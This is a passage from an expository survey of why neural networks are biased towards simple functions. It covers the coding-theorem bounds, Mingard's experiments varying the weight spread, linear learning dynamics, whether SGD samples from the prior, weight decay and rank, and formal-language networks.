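where d doesn't depend on x. The left-hand side is easy to see, because the coin produces the shortest program, which has K(x) bits, with probability 2^(−K(x)). The right-hand side is the harder part. It means that all the longer programs that print x add no more than a constant factor.

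A version of the right-hand side also holds for neural networks, although they are not universal machines and their weights are not programs. Mingard (2025) explains why in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, using an argument with three premises.

The first is that the map from weights to functions is itself simple. A short program can state how many layers there are, what each unit does and how to draw the weights. It doesn't have to list the weights, since they are the map's input. With that program, and unlimited time, a computer could run through every setting of the weights (to some fixed precision) and work out P(f) for every function. It could then give each function a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, as in the ideal code of the previous section. The program and the codeword together describe f, so

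K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, which is the same as P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c)

The constant c accounts for the length of the network's description. If an enormous arbitrary list determined which function each weight setting produced, c would be so large that the bound would be uninformative.

The second premise is that many weight settings give the same function. If each function had exactly one setting, and all settings were equally likely, P(f) would be the same for every function.

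The third is that the map is biased, meaning that the shares are very unequal. The bound doesn't establish this. A map that gave every column a probability of 2^−128 would also satisfy it, because no column needs much more than 128 bits to describe. The bound only implies that any function far more probable than average must be simple, since a complex function can't have a high probability. The perceptron proof is useful because, as *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* points out, it shows that a bias exists, whereas the argument from the coding theorem assumes one.

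With a computable stand-in K̃ in place of K, the bound becomes

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b)

Here a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure but not on f, and researchers estimate them from the data.

This is an upper bound and nothing more. It says that common functions are simple, which is different from saying that simple functions are common. Mingard gives a lower bound as well, and a short argument shows where it comes from. Suppose it takes p bits to write down a setting of the weights, and N of the 2^p settings compute f. One can then identify any one of those settings, θ, by describing f and giving the position of θ in the list of N, which takes log₂ N bits. K(θ) is therefore at most about K(f) + log₂ N. Since P(f) = N/2^p, this rearranges to

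P(f) ≥ 2^(−K(f) − [p − K(θ)] + constant)

The bracket measures how much more orderly θ is than a typical random setting of the weights. If some random-looking setting computes f, the bracket is close to zero and P(f) is close to the upper bound. If only very orderly settings compute f, as with parity, P(f) can be far below the bound, even when the program for f is short.

### Turning the bias down

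Random networks favour simple functions and trained networks do well on new data, but this doesn't show that the first fact explains the second. For most networks there is no way to change the bias and see what happens, but Mingard and colleagues found a way to do it. They replaced the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and varied the spread (standard deviation) of the random weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Otherwise they used the ten-layer network described at the start, and they drew 10^8 sets of weights for each spread.

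When the spread is small, a tanh network's internal values for two different inputs grow more alike with each layer. This is called the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, where the spread is large, even similar inputs drift apart until their internal values no longer show that they were similar. Mingard and colleagues show that with infinite depth, width and spread, each row's output is in effect an independent coin toss, so every column has the same probability and the bias disappears.

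For infinitely deep tanh networks, the border lies at σ_w = 1. With ten layers, the change is gradual and becomes noticeable only at about σ_w = 1.5. ReLU networks have no such transition, roughly because doubling everything that feeds a ReLU unit doubles its output, which doesn't change the sign of the final result.

At σ_w = 1 the tanh network's P(f) looked much like that of a ReLU network, but the bias weakened as σ_w grew. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, which is a very strong bias by that measure. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, so even the simplest functions have a probability of around 3 × 10^−14, and a hundred million draws would almost certainly miss them.

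They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 rows, from a thousand random starting points for each target, and stopped each run when the network first got all 64 right. On simple targets, the network that started at σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors on the other 64 rows than the σ_w = 8 network. Typically, the σ_w = 1 network ended on a function simpler than the target and the σ_w = 8 network on a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among all the columns that fit the training rows, did no better than chance on any target.

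The two networks had the same number of weights, could represent the same functions and fitted the training rows equally well, so none of those things can explain the difference. The experiment doesn't isolate the bias perfectly, because changing the spread may affect training in other ways too, but it is much better evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks.

### How strong the bias has to be

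It may seem odd that a factor of 10^25 is not enough. The explanation is that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the probability of drawing some function of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1

The two exponentials cancel, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat P(K) at σ_w = 1. An untrained network of this kind therefore produces complex tables about as often as simple ones, but because there are vastly more complex tables, a given simple table is much more probable than a given complex one.

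If the prior falls more slowly, as 2^(−aK) where a is less than 1, the cancellation fails and P(K) grows as 2^((1−a)K). At σ_w = 8, nearly all draws gave complex tables.

A rough calculation shows how this leads to overfitting. Suppose the true rule has a complexity of 30 bits and the learner has seen 64 rows. A function unrelated to the true rule matches all 64 by accident with probability 2^−64. There are about 2^128 functions of the highest complexity, so about 2^64 of them fit. With a prior of 2^(−K), each has a relative weight of 2^−128. Together they weigh 2^−64, which is negligible next to the true rule's 2^−30. With a prior of 2^(−K/2), each weighs 2^−64 and together they weigh 1, while the true rule weighs 2^−15. The learner is then about 30,000 times as likely to end up with a complex function as with the true rule, although the true rule is far more probable than any one of them.

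Mingard and colleagues also tested this by discarding every solution more complex than a chosen limit, this time with 100 training rows. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further made the unbiased learner steadily worse, because each increase allowed more complex functions. The σ_w = 1 network's performance hardly changed, because it rarely learned those functions.

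In the thesis, Mingard examines how weak the bias can be before learning suffers. If we rank functions from most to least probable, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, so a prior of 2^(−aK) is roughly 1/rank^a. The case a = 1 is known as Zipf's law, after a similar pattern in word frequencies. Mingard proves that for very large sets of inputs, any a below 1 leaves some minimum error on unseen inputs, even if the ranking suits the target perfectly. With half the inputs visible, Mingard's equation gives at least 29 per cent wrong answers for a = 0.5 but only 0.2 per cent for a = 0.9. Rankings that suit the target less well can do much worse. If a is above 1, the bias is too strong, and the learner fails to fit many targets even on the training data.

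### The objection that the system is tiny

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee calls a ten-layer network on seven binary inputs "extremely unrealistic" and proposes limiting the title to the question of whether networks of exactly that size show signs of an Occam's razor.

Mingard and colleagues answered by comparing their small system to the Ising model in physics, which explains a good deal about magnetism even though it reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down. They argued that the puzzle of overfitting is fully present in their system, because 2^64 functions fit the training rows and the network can be made to learn bad ones. Their calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. In a further test with 128 binary inputs, an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger weight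 spread didn't generalise at all.

Another referee's objection is probably better. Mathematicians can already analyse infinitely wide networks as kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and can work out when such methods generalise. The authors replied that this theory gives the size of the error for a given network and target, but doesn't explain why networks and real targets should suit each other. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

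The analogy with magnets justifies studying a small system first, but it can't show that large networks behave the same way, which makes the evidence from images important. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Errors on new images rose as they increased the weight spread, and also as they added layers, which pushes a network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, random draws with a larger spread also gave more complex functions. When they scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the network with the stronger bias towards simple functions lost much of its advantage.

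These results agree with those for truth tables, but they are weaker evidence. The complexity score for images estimates how densely the boundaries between the network's answers run through the data, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had compared complexity measures on image datasets, as had been done for truth tables. The networks were also plain and trained on few images. The results make it more likely that the explanation applies beyond the seven-switch truth tables, but they don't show how much of a large modern model's success it accounts for.

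### A network that works like a formula

Lempel-Ziv complexity has no particular connection with how a network computes, so Mingard designed a network for which the natural measure is the length of the shortest "or of ands" (DNF) formula. Each hidden unit has one weight per switch. A weight of 1 means that the switch must be up, −1 that it must be down, and 0 that it doesn't matter. The unit is active only when all its requirements hold, so it computes one "and" term. The output unit joins the terms with "or", and a random sign determines whether the whole column is reversed. Every setting of the weights therefore corresponds to a formula, and the number of non-zero weights in the first layer is the number of literals in that formula.

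With four switches, 10^8 random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Those with short formulas were generally far more common, partly because random terms together tend to cover every row. With seven switches and 128 hidden units, for example, a random term is true in a given row with probability (2/3)^7, or about 6 per cent, so the chance that all 128 terms are false in that row is less than 1 in 2,000. More than nine draws in ten therefore give a column of all 1s or, after a reversal, all 0s.

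This network is very unlikely to compute parity. No term in parity's formula can leave out a switch, so every hidden unit must either be one of 64 complete terms or have all its weights equal to zero. A random unit meets this condition about 3 per cent of the time, and all 128 must meet it, so parity's probability is below 10^−195, compared with an average of 3 × 10^−39 over all tables. Mingard also finds that parity rules are much rarer than other functions whose shortest formulas are equally long. So even in a network made to match formulas, formula length doesn't fully determine how probable a function is.

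The thesis then uses this network to study weight decay, a common training method that adds a penalty for large weights. Here the penalty applies to every non-zero weight, so it in effect penalizes each literal. By Mingard's approximation, it multiplies a function's posterior probability by e^(−λK), where K is the length of the function's shortest formula and λ is the strength of the penalty. Since these weights can't change smoothly, the thesis trains the network by random search instead of gradient descent, accepting or rejecting small changes.

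Without the penalty, the network could eventually learn parity rules on up to four of the seven switches, but never did better than chance when the rule used six or seven. A penalty of λ = 0.01 improved its results for rules on up to four switches. When the target was parity on four, the trained network got every row right, and its weights exactly matched the shortest formula, which has eight terms. For parity on all seven, more training data made its answers on the hidden rows worse. This is probably because the network fills in a hidden row to agree with its neighbours, but in parity every neighbour has the opposite answer, so each additional visible neighbour makes the wrong answer more likely.

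The gains from weight decay also show that P(f) is only part of a learner's bias. A training method can strengthen the preference for short formulas that random weights already have. Mingard notes that the model does not fully connect the theory to ordinary networks, whose weights vary continuously.

### Architectures that favour complexity

Most of the experiments so far used truth tables, and most of the networks had ReLU or tanh units. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared a wider range of designs. They drew random weights for networks with two continuous inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They then scored each picture by its average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it and how well it compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

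ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures almost every time, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Some close relatives of the ReLU behaved similarly. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped (Gaussian) units, complexity rose dramatically as the weights grew or the layers multiplied. Other components had an effect too:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit, even in deep networks.
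- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights.
- Gating, which multiplies internal values together, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.
- The number of units per layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture biases it towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. As an extreme case, they built a network that adds up waves of all frequencies with random strengths. The pictures it produces look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. The bias of untrained transformers also depends on their components.

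A preference for complexity can be an advantage. In one experiment, the right answer was the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by some number, which changes rapidly as the inputs change. ReLU networks learned only the easiest of three versions of this task. On the other two, they could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new cases. Some networks with other units learned all three versions after the researchers tuned them towards higher complexity. Others failed even after tuning, so the right level of complexity is not sufficient. Two architectures can have the same complexity score and still produce visibly different patterns.

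### Whether the bias is inherent

Mingard and colleagues call the bias "inbuilt", and Teney and colleagues deny that networks have an inherent simplicity bias, but their findings are compatible. Both report that ReLU networks keep the bias whether the weights are small or large, and that tanh networks lose it when the weights are large. The bias is inherent in the sense that it exists before training. However, only some combinations of architecture and weight distribution have it, so an engineer can build a network without it.

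Most networks in use do have this bias, probably because of how researchers selected their designs. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they worked on real data, where simple patterns are common. If so, data influenced the bias through researchers' design choices, even though an individual network doesn't have to learn it.

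In the thesis, Mingard sampled plain, convolutional, transformer and graph networks on several kinds of data and found that P(f) followed Zipf's law in nearly every case. But plain and convolutional networks, though equally selective, ranked the functions in different orders. Zipf's law also doesn't guarantee a useful bias, since Mingard shows that it arises even in a model that ignores all structure in its inputs.

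Which rules are simple for a network also depends on the inputs people choose to give it. If the lamp network had an eighth input that indicated whether an odd number of switches was up, parity would be a one-input rule, and random weights would produce it about as often as they produce "the lamp follows the third switch".

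## What gradient training adds to the bias

Training a large network starts from one random setting of its weights and improves it step by step, rather than drawing random settings until one fits the data. It may still end on each function about as often as random drawing would, in which case P(f), the probability of a function under random weights, accounts for the whole bias. Or the steps may favour some functions more than P(f) predicts. Gradient descent learns some things before others, and in the simplest networks researchers can work out the order exactly. It is harder to determine whether that order affects the function that training ends on.

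### Why strong patterns come first

In a linear network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. With two layers of weights, the network computes y = W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same functions, but the second layer changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

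Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), uses an example with a few living things, slightly adapted here. The network must learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs are whitened (they don't overlap and are equally strong).

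Training then uses only the information in the table of which item has which property. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties and has a strength s. This table has four modes. One is the average of all the items and another separates animals from plants, and both have strength √3, or about 1.73. The other two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose, and both have strength 1.

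For a single mode, let v be the weight from the item pattern to the hidden layer and w the weight from there to the property pattern. The network's own version of the mode has strength a = vw, and gradient descent reduces the squared error (s − a)². How fast each weight changes depends on the size of the other:

τ dv/dt = w(s − a) and τ dw/dt = v(s − a)

Here τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. The product rule gives

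τ da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a)

Gradient descent keeps v² − w² constant, so if both weights start close to zero they soon become nearly equal in size. Then v² + w² is about 2a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. If a starts at a small value ε, it comes within ε of s after a time of about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε), so the network learns strong modes first. With a starting value of 0.001, a network that is halfway to separating animals from plants has learned only 7 per cent of the difference between canary and salmon. In a single-layer network the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode reaches half its final value at the same time, 0.69τ.

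Each new mode raises the rank of the table the network computes, so by that measure the function starts simple and becomes more complex in steps. But s measures how much of the data a pattern accounts for, not how simple it is, so a rule that is easy to state but applies to few items is learned late. Saxe and colleagues proposed the model as an account of child development, because children generally learn broad categories before finer ones. The model matches that order, but Bayesian models that involve no neural network offer a rival account of how people discover such categories.

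The exact solution assumes a special starting point at which the modes don't interfere with each other. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) found that networks that start from ordinary random weights behave much the same after a lag, during which their modes line up with those in the data. Stronger modes also line up sooner. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds the noise from estimating the error on a few examples at a time. Five modes still appeared in order of strength, though each took longer. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with tanh units on 32 items with 1,000 features. They found learning curves close to the linear ones, but warned that this probably depends on the task.

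### The role of small initial weights

The order depends on the weights starting small. Suppose instead that v starts at 10, w starts at 0, and s is about 1. The network's version of the mode still starts at zero, but w only has to grow to about 0.1, so v² + w² stays close to 100 throughout training. Every mode that starts this way approaches its target at the same rate, as in the single-layer network. Researchers call this the lazy regime, because the weights hardly move, and call training from small weights the rich regime.

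The size of the starting weights can also change the final function. Suppose a two-layer linear network must fill in a two-by-two grid whose three known entries are all 1. Any fourth entry fits the data, but only 1 gives a grid of rank 1. From very small weights, one mode grows first, and it can fit all three known entries before the second mode has grown noticeably. Training then has almost no error left to correct, so the fourth entry ends up close to 1. A wide network with large starting weights can fit the known entries through slight changes to many weights, which leave the fourth entry near its starting value.

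In the grid, the network keeps the simple solution it learns first, because the data don't fully determine the solution and the simple one fits them before anything more complex develops. With the four living things, the data determine every property of every item, so the one-layer and two-layer networks end on the same table, and the order of learning affects the result only if training is stopped early.

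### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Two findings from 2019, summarised in Lai and Jin's *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), suggested that ordinary networks also learn simple things first. Rahaman and colleagues used Fourier analysis to show that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function early in training and the rapidly varying parts later, which they called spectral bias. Kalimeris and colleagues compared networks in training with linear classifiers such as the perceptron. They found that a linear classifier could explain most of a network's predictions in the first phase of training, even though the network was capable of far more. They also reported that the network kept this linear part as it went on to fit all the data.

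Refinetti and colleagues (2023) made simplified copies of a set of photographs, keeping each class's mean and pairwise correlations between pixels but removing all finer structure. Early in training, networks trained on such a copy did about as well on real photographs as networks trained on the photographs themselves, and they fell behind only later. Networks therefore seem to use means and pairwise statistics first and higher-order statistics afterwards.

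Belrose and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing images so that the simple statistics of one class, such as means and correlations, matched those of another. Early in training, networks treated the edited images as members of the other class. They also did well on artificial images that shared only the simple statistics of real ones, but lost this ability as training went on. Language models followed a similar course with the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences. Kalimeris and colleagues' networks kept the linear part they learned early, whereas these networks later stopped relying on simple statistics.

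These three findings may partly be the same effect measured in different ways, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. For example, a classifier that uses only the difference between two class means is linear, and linear functions are also among the slowest-varying functions.

Recent work on forecasting found that spectral bias is stronger in some models than in others. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied large models that predict how a series of numbers will continue. Many of these models read the series in patches of several numbers at a time. Yu and colleagues gave versions of one model with different patch sizes a signal made of a slow wave and a fast wave. The version with patches of 16 numbers largely missed the fast wave, while smaller patches captured at least part of it.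 The bias was still present after full training, but its strength depended on patch size, a design choice unrelated to gradient descent. Yu and colleagues suspect that the data contribute too, since in many real series the main trends are slow and the fast part is mostly noise.

### Does training just sample from the prior?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly measured how often training ends on each function, which the evidence on order does little to show. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, each time from different random weights. The task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They identified each resulting function by its answers on 100 further images. About 10^30 functions defined this way agree with the training data. They also drew a million functions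 from the Bayesian posterior, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. A few dozen functions made up 90 per cent of the total under either method, and the probabilities the two methods gave each of these functions were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several other optimisers and for networks trained on film reviews and pictures of clothing.

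Their explanation is that some functions occupy a vastly larger volume of weights than others, so the set of starting points from which training reaches such a function is probably much larger too, whatever route the optimiser takes. If so, the agreement should break down when the volumes are closer in size. They tested this by giving 20 per cent of the training images random labels, which brings the functions' probabilities closer together. The functions that both methods found still had 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs ended on them. Training on noisy data therefore departed from the prior, and this raised the error rate from 5.8 per cent for the posterior draws to 13.4 per cent for the trained networks.

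The truth-table experiments support the same conclusion. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by a measure of how well functions at that level fit the data. The product predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found. Their comparison of small and large starting weights is weaker evidence, because large weights may take training out of the rich regime as well as weakening the prior.

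Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient training with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting gets every training example right. They reported that networks found this way generalise about as well as trained ones, and concluded that the architecture matters more than the optimiser. Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with a different measure of training error, but not with their network that has no bias towards any level of complexity. Guess and check therefore works only if most random settings already give suitable functions.

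Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objected that Chiang and colleagues had compared random sampling with badly trained networks. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, SGD got 83.6 per cent of new images right and guess and check got 82.8. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD got 96.3 per cent right. The larger weights had produced large outputs, so the error was already tiny once the network had all the training answers right, and learning practically stopped. Guess and check didn't benefit from smaller weights, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its answers unchanged. Making the network wider improved SGD and hardly affected guess and check, which suggests the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Extra depth harmed both about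 equally, which suggests the harm came from the architecture.

Guess and check becomes impossibly slow with more than a few dozen examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) handled more examples, using networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. They used a method from physics that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to accuracy levels it has already visited often. This method can estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, even when such settings are far too rare to find by guessing.

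| Study | Task | Training images | Correct on new images, random sampling | Correct on new images, gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | 0 or 7 | 16 | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Mingard and colleagues | Even or odd | 10,000 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

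The tasks and networks differ, so only the gap within each row is comparable. In Pakman and colleagues' smallest network, the gap shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5 as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that training and sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 20,000. This trend would explain much of the dispute, since Peleg and Hein used very few examples and Mingard and colleagues used many. But in a deeper network on the same digits, the gap grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Networks with only two possible values per weight are also unusual, and nobody has run the same test on a large modern model.

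Two recent sets of proofs show that the bias depends heavily on the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct a low-rank grid from partial information, as in the two-by-two example. They proved that as such a network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data. In a wide linear network, each entry of the grid is a sum of many random products, and the entries become independent, so the three known 1s carry no information about the fourth entry. But for linear networks with suitably rescaled weights, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. Multiplying many random grids together gives a grid close to rank 1, so greater depth favors low-rank grids. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and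 depth.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They considered a network of width W and depth D whose weights someone draws at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit n data points. If a smaller network of width w and depth d also explains the data, then the large network's error rate on new inputs is at most about

wdWD / n

apart from constants and logarithms. The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, so functions that small networks can compute take up much of the volume. A network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 has about nine million weights. If a network with w = 10 and d = 2 explains the data, wdWD is only 200,000. Even so, the guarantee says nothing until n is well above that, which is far more data than any experiment in the table used. It also gives an upper limit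 on the error of random sampling and doesn't show whether gradient descent would do better.

These results suggest that the prior is the main source of the bias in ordinary networks with plenty of clean data. Gradient descent can add substantially to the bias when data are scarce or when the architecture has little bias of its own, as in wide linear networks. How much it adds depends on the initial weights. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, most of its contribution disappeared when those weights were too large.

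### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Even where training and sampling broadly agree, an engineer's choices change how often training finds each function. In one of Mingard and colleagues' experiments on even and odd digits, the error rate was 1.13 per cent when each step used 32 images and 2.67 per cent when it used 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with 512 images lowered the error rate to 2.14 per cent. With a different measure of training error, larger batches lowered the error rate. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because they concern the difference between good networks and slightly better ones. These effects don't explain why networks avoid the vast number of bad solutions.

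Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that favoured short formulas in the "or of ands" network, can have a stronger effect. In a linear network it favours low rank, and the equations for a single mode show why. To produce a mode of strength s with two weights, vw must equal s, and v² + w² is smallest when both weights are √s. The cheapest way to represent the mode therefore costs 2s. With L layers the cost is

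L × s^(2/L)

Suppose one solution has two modes of strength 1 and another has a single mode of strength 2. With two layers, both have a penalty of 4. With four layers, the penalty is 8 for the first and about 5.7 for the second. As the number of layers L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero mode, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of modes, which is the rank.

Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, proved that with three or more layers of weights and a small enough learning rate, the noise in SGD can move a network from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but never back. SGD trains on one known entry of the grid at a time. If by chance it draws entries from only a few columns for long enough, weight decay shrinks the rest of the network's solution almost to nothing. In a deep network, a mode that close to zero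 grows more slowly than weight decay shrinks it, so it can't recover. In an experiment on a two-by-two grid, the network dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot split off copies of the network before and after the drop and trained them to fit the data. Only the copies from after the drop got the missing entry right.

The result conflicts with a common view of SGD as a sampler. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) showed that SGD would behave like a sampler from the Bayesian posterior if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. Wang and Jacot find that the noise is strong in directions that keep or lower the rank and almost absent in those that raise it. SGD in their networks can't move back to a higher rank, which a sampler could do.

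They acknowledge that the wait for such a drop can be extremely long, and that their proof assumes SGD picks each entry independently, whereas in practice it usually goes through the data in a shuffled order. The same theorem also implies that if training continued forever, the rank would eventually fall to 1 or less, leaving the network too simple to fit training data that require a higher rank.

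## Cases where trained networks miss the simplest rule or are misled by it

Weight decay can fail to keep a network at a simple rule the network already computes, even though it favours low rank in linear networks and short formulas in the "or of ands" network. Abudy and colleagues started with networks that solved their tasks exactly, and training with the usual penalties moved them away from the exact solutions. Networks can also settle on a simple rule when a more complicated one would work better.

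### Training that leaves an exact solution

The tasks use six formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow precise rules. In a^n b^n, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. In Dyck-1, each string is a sequence of correctly matched brackets. The other four are a^n b^n c^n, a language with two kinds of bracket (Dyck-2), nested sums of 1s, and a tiny fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The networks are recurrent, meaning their units can pass values to the next step, so a network can count the a's and then count down through the b's.

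For each language, Abudy and colleagues had an exact network, meaning one whose probabilities match those of the random source that produces the strings. They built two by hand and took the other four from earlier searches. They put the exact network into the starting population of a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the ones that score best. The score combined the fit to 500 sample strings with a penalty, which was either the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1), the sum of their squares (L2, as in weight decay), or the network's description length in bits. They also ran the search with no penalty, only a cap on description length at three times that of the exact network.

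The test gap in the table is the percentage by which the bits needed to encode the test strings exceed the minimum possible.

| Language | Penalty | Description length after full search (bits) | Test gap, full search | Test gap, weights only | Test gap, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | (exact network at the start) | 139 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| a^n b^n | Description length | 139 | 0.1% | 0.1% | not possible |
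| a^n b^n | L1 | 460 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| a^n b^n | L2 | 600 | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| a^n b^n | None | 430 | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Dyck-1 | (exact network at the start) | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Dyck-1 | Description length | 113 | 0.1% | 0.1% | not possible |
| Dyck-1 | L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-1 | L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Dyck-1 | None | 353 | 15.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

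The exact network does not fit the training strings best because the 500 strings are only a sample. In a^n b^n the source adds another a with probability 0.7, but the share in the sample will differ slightly from 0.7, and a network that reproduces the sample's share fits better. The L2 search ended on a network that needed 17 fewer bits than the exact network for the training strings but 461 more for its own description. That network scores worse under a description-length penalty but better under the L2 penalty, because its squared weights add up to about 3, compared with 15 for the exact network. It is better on both parts of the L2 score, so changing the strength of the penalty would not have reversed the ranking.

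The sizes of the gaps are partly arbitrary. Every gap above 7 per cent in the table comes from a network that assigned zero probability to a symbol that then appeared, which makes the true score infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10^−10, so each such error adds about 33 bits to the score. The best possible score for a^n b^n is 2.94 bits per string, so such errors on strings with a total probability of 1 per cent are enough to produce the 11.4 per cent gap.

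When the algorithm could change only the weights, the L2 gap for a^n b^n shrank to 0.1 per cent, so most of the original gap for that language depended on added units and connections. For the fragment of English, the gap was still 39.3 per cent under L2, compared with 0.8 per cent under the description-length penalty.

Gradient descent also moved away from the exact solutions. An exact network is not at a minimum of the training score, because slightly shrinking every weight lowers the L1 or L2 penalty, and fitting the weights slightly more closely to the sample lowers the training error. Performance fell a little for a^n b^n and more for Dyck-1. With L1 or L2, the fit to the Dyck-1 training strings also got worse, which suggests that the penalty, which Abudy and colleagues tried at only one strength, was too strong.

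Description length changed much more, rising from 274 bits to more than 5,500 for a^n b^n. Gradient descent needs smooth units, so it started from a different exact network. A step that moves a weight from 1/10 to 0.0997 lowers the L2 penalty, but the new weight, 997/10,000, takes more bits to write down, as 0.02234 did earlier.

The description-length penalty didn't always preserve the exact rule either. It shortened the Dyck-2 network from 579 bits to 327 but left a test gap of 2.0 per cent, because the shorter description saved far more bits than the worse fit added. Some of the starting networks also came from searches that had used the same penalty, which gives it an advantage. All the networks are small, and genetic search is slower than gradient descent, but gradient descent can't minimise this kind of description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes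 a description-length objective for transformers that training can optimise.

Small weights and short descriptions come back together if the weights have limited precision. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, requires every weight to be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ. The smallest total weight that suffices to compute a function f, counted in steps, is then approximately

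K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the approximation improves as K(f) grows. Each non-zero weight contributes at least one step, so a small total means few non-zero weights, and none of them can hold extra information in its decimal places. The information has to be in the positions of the non-zero weights, and each position is worth about log₂ K(f) bits. The proof covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer over and over, and it concerns the smallest possible weights rather than the ones training finds. It doesn't conflict with Abudy and colleagues' results, because their weights could be arbitrarily precise fractions.

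### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an easy feature that predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change. A network that has to tell white swans from bears can get most pictures right from colour alone, but it will then mistake polar bears for swans. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, then test how strongly networks prefer easy features.

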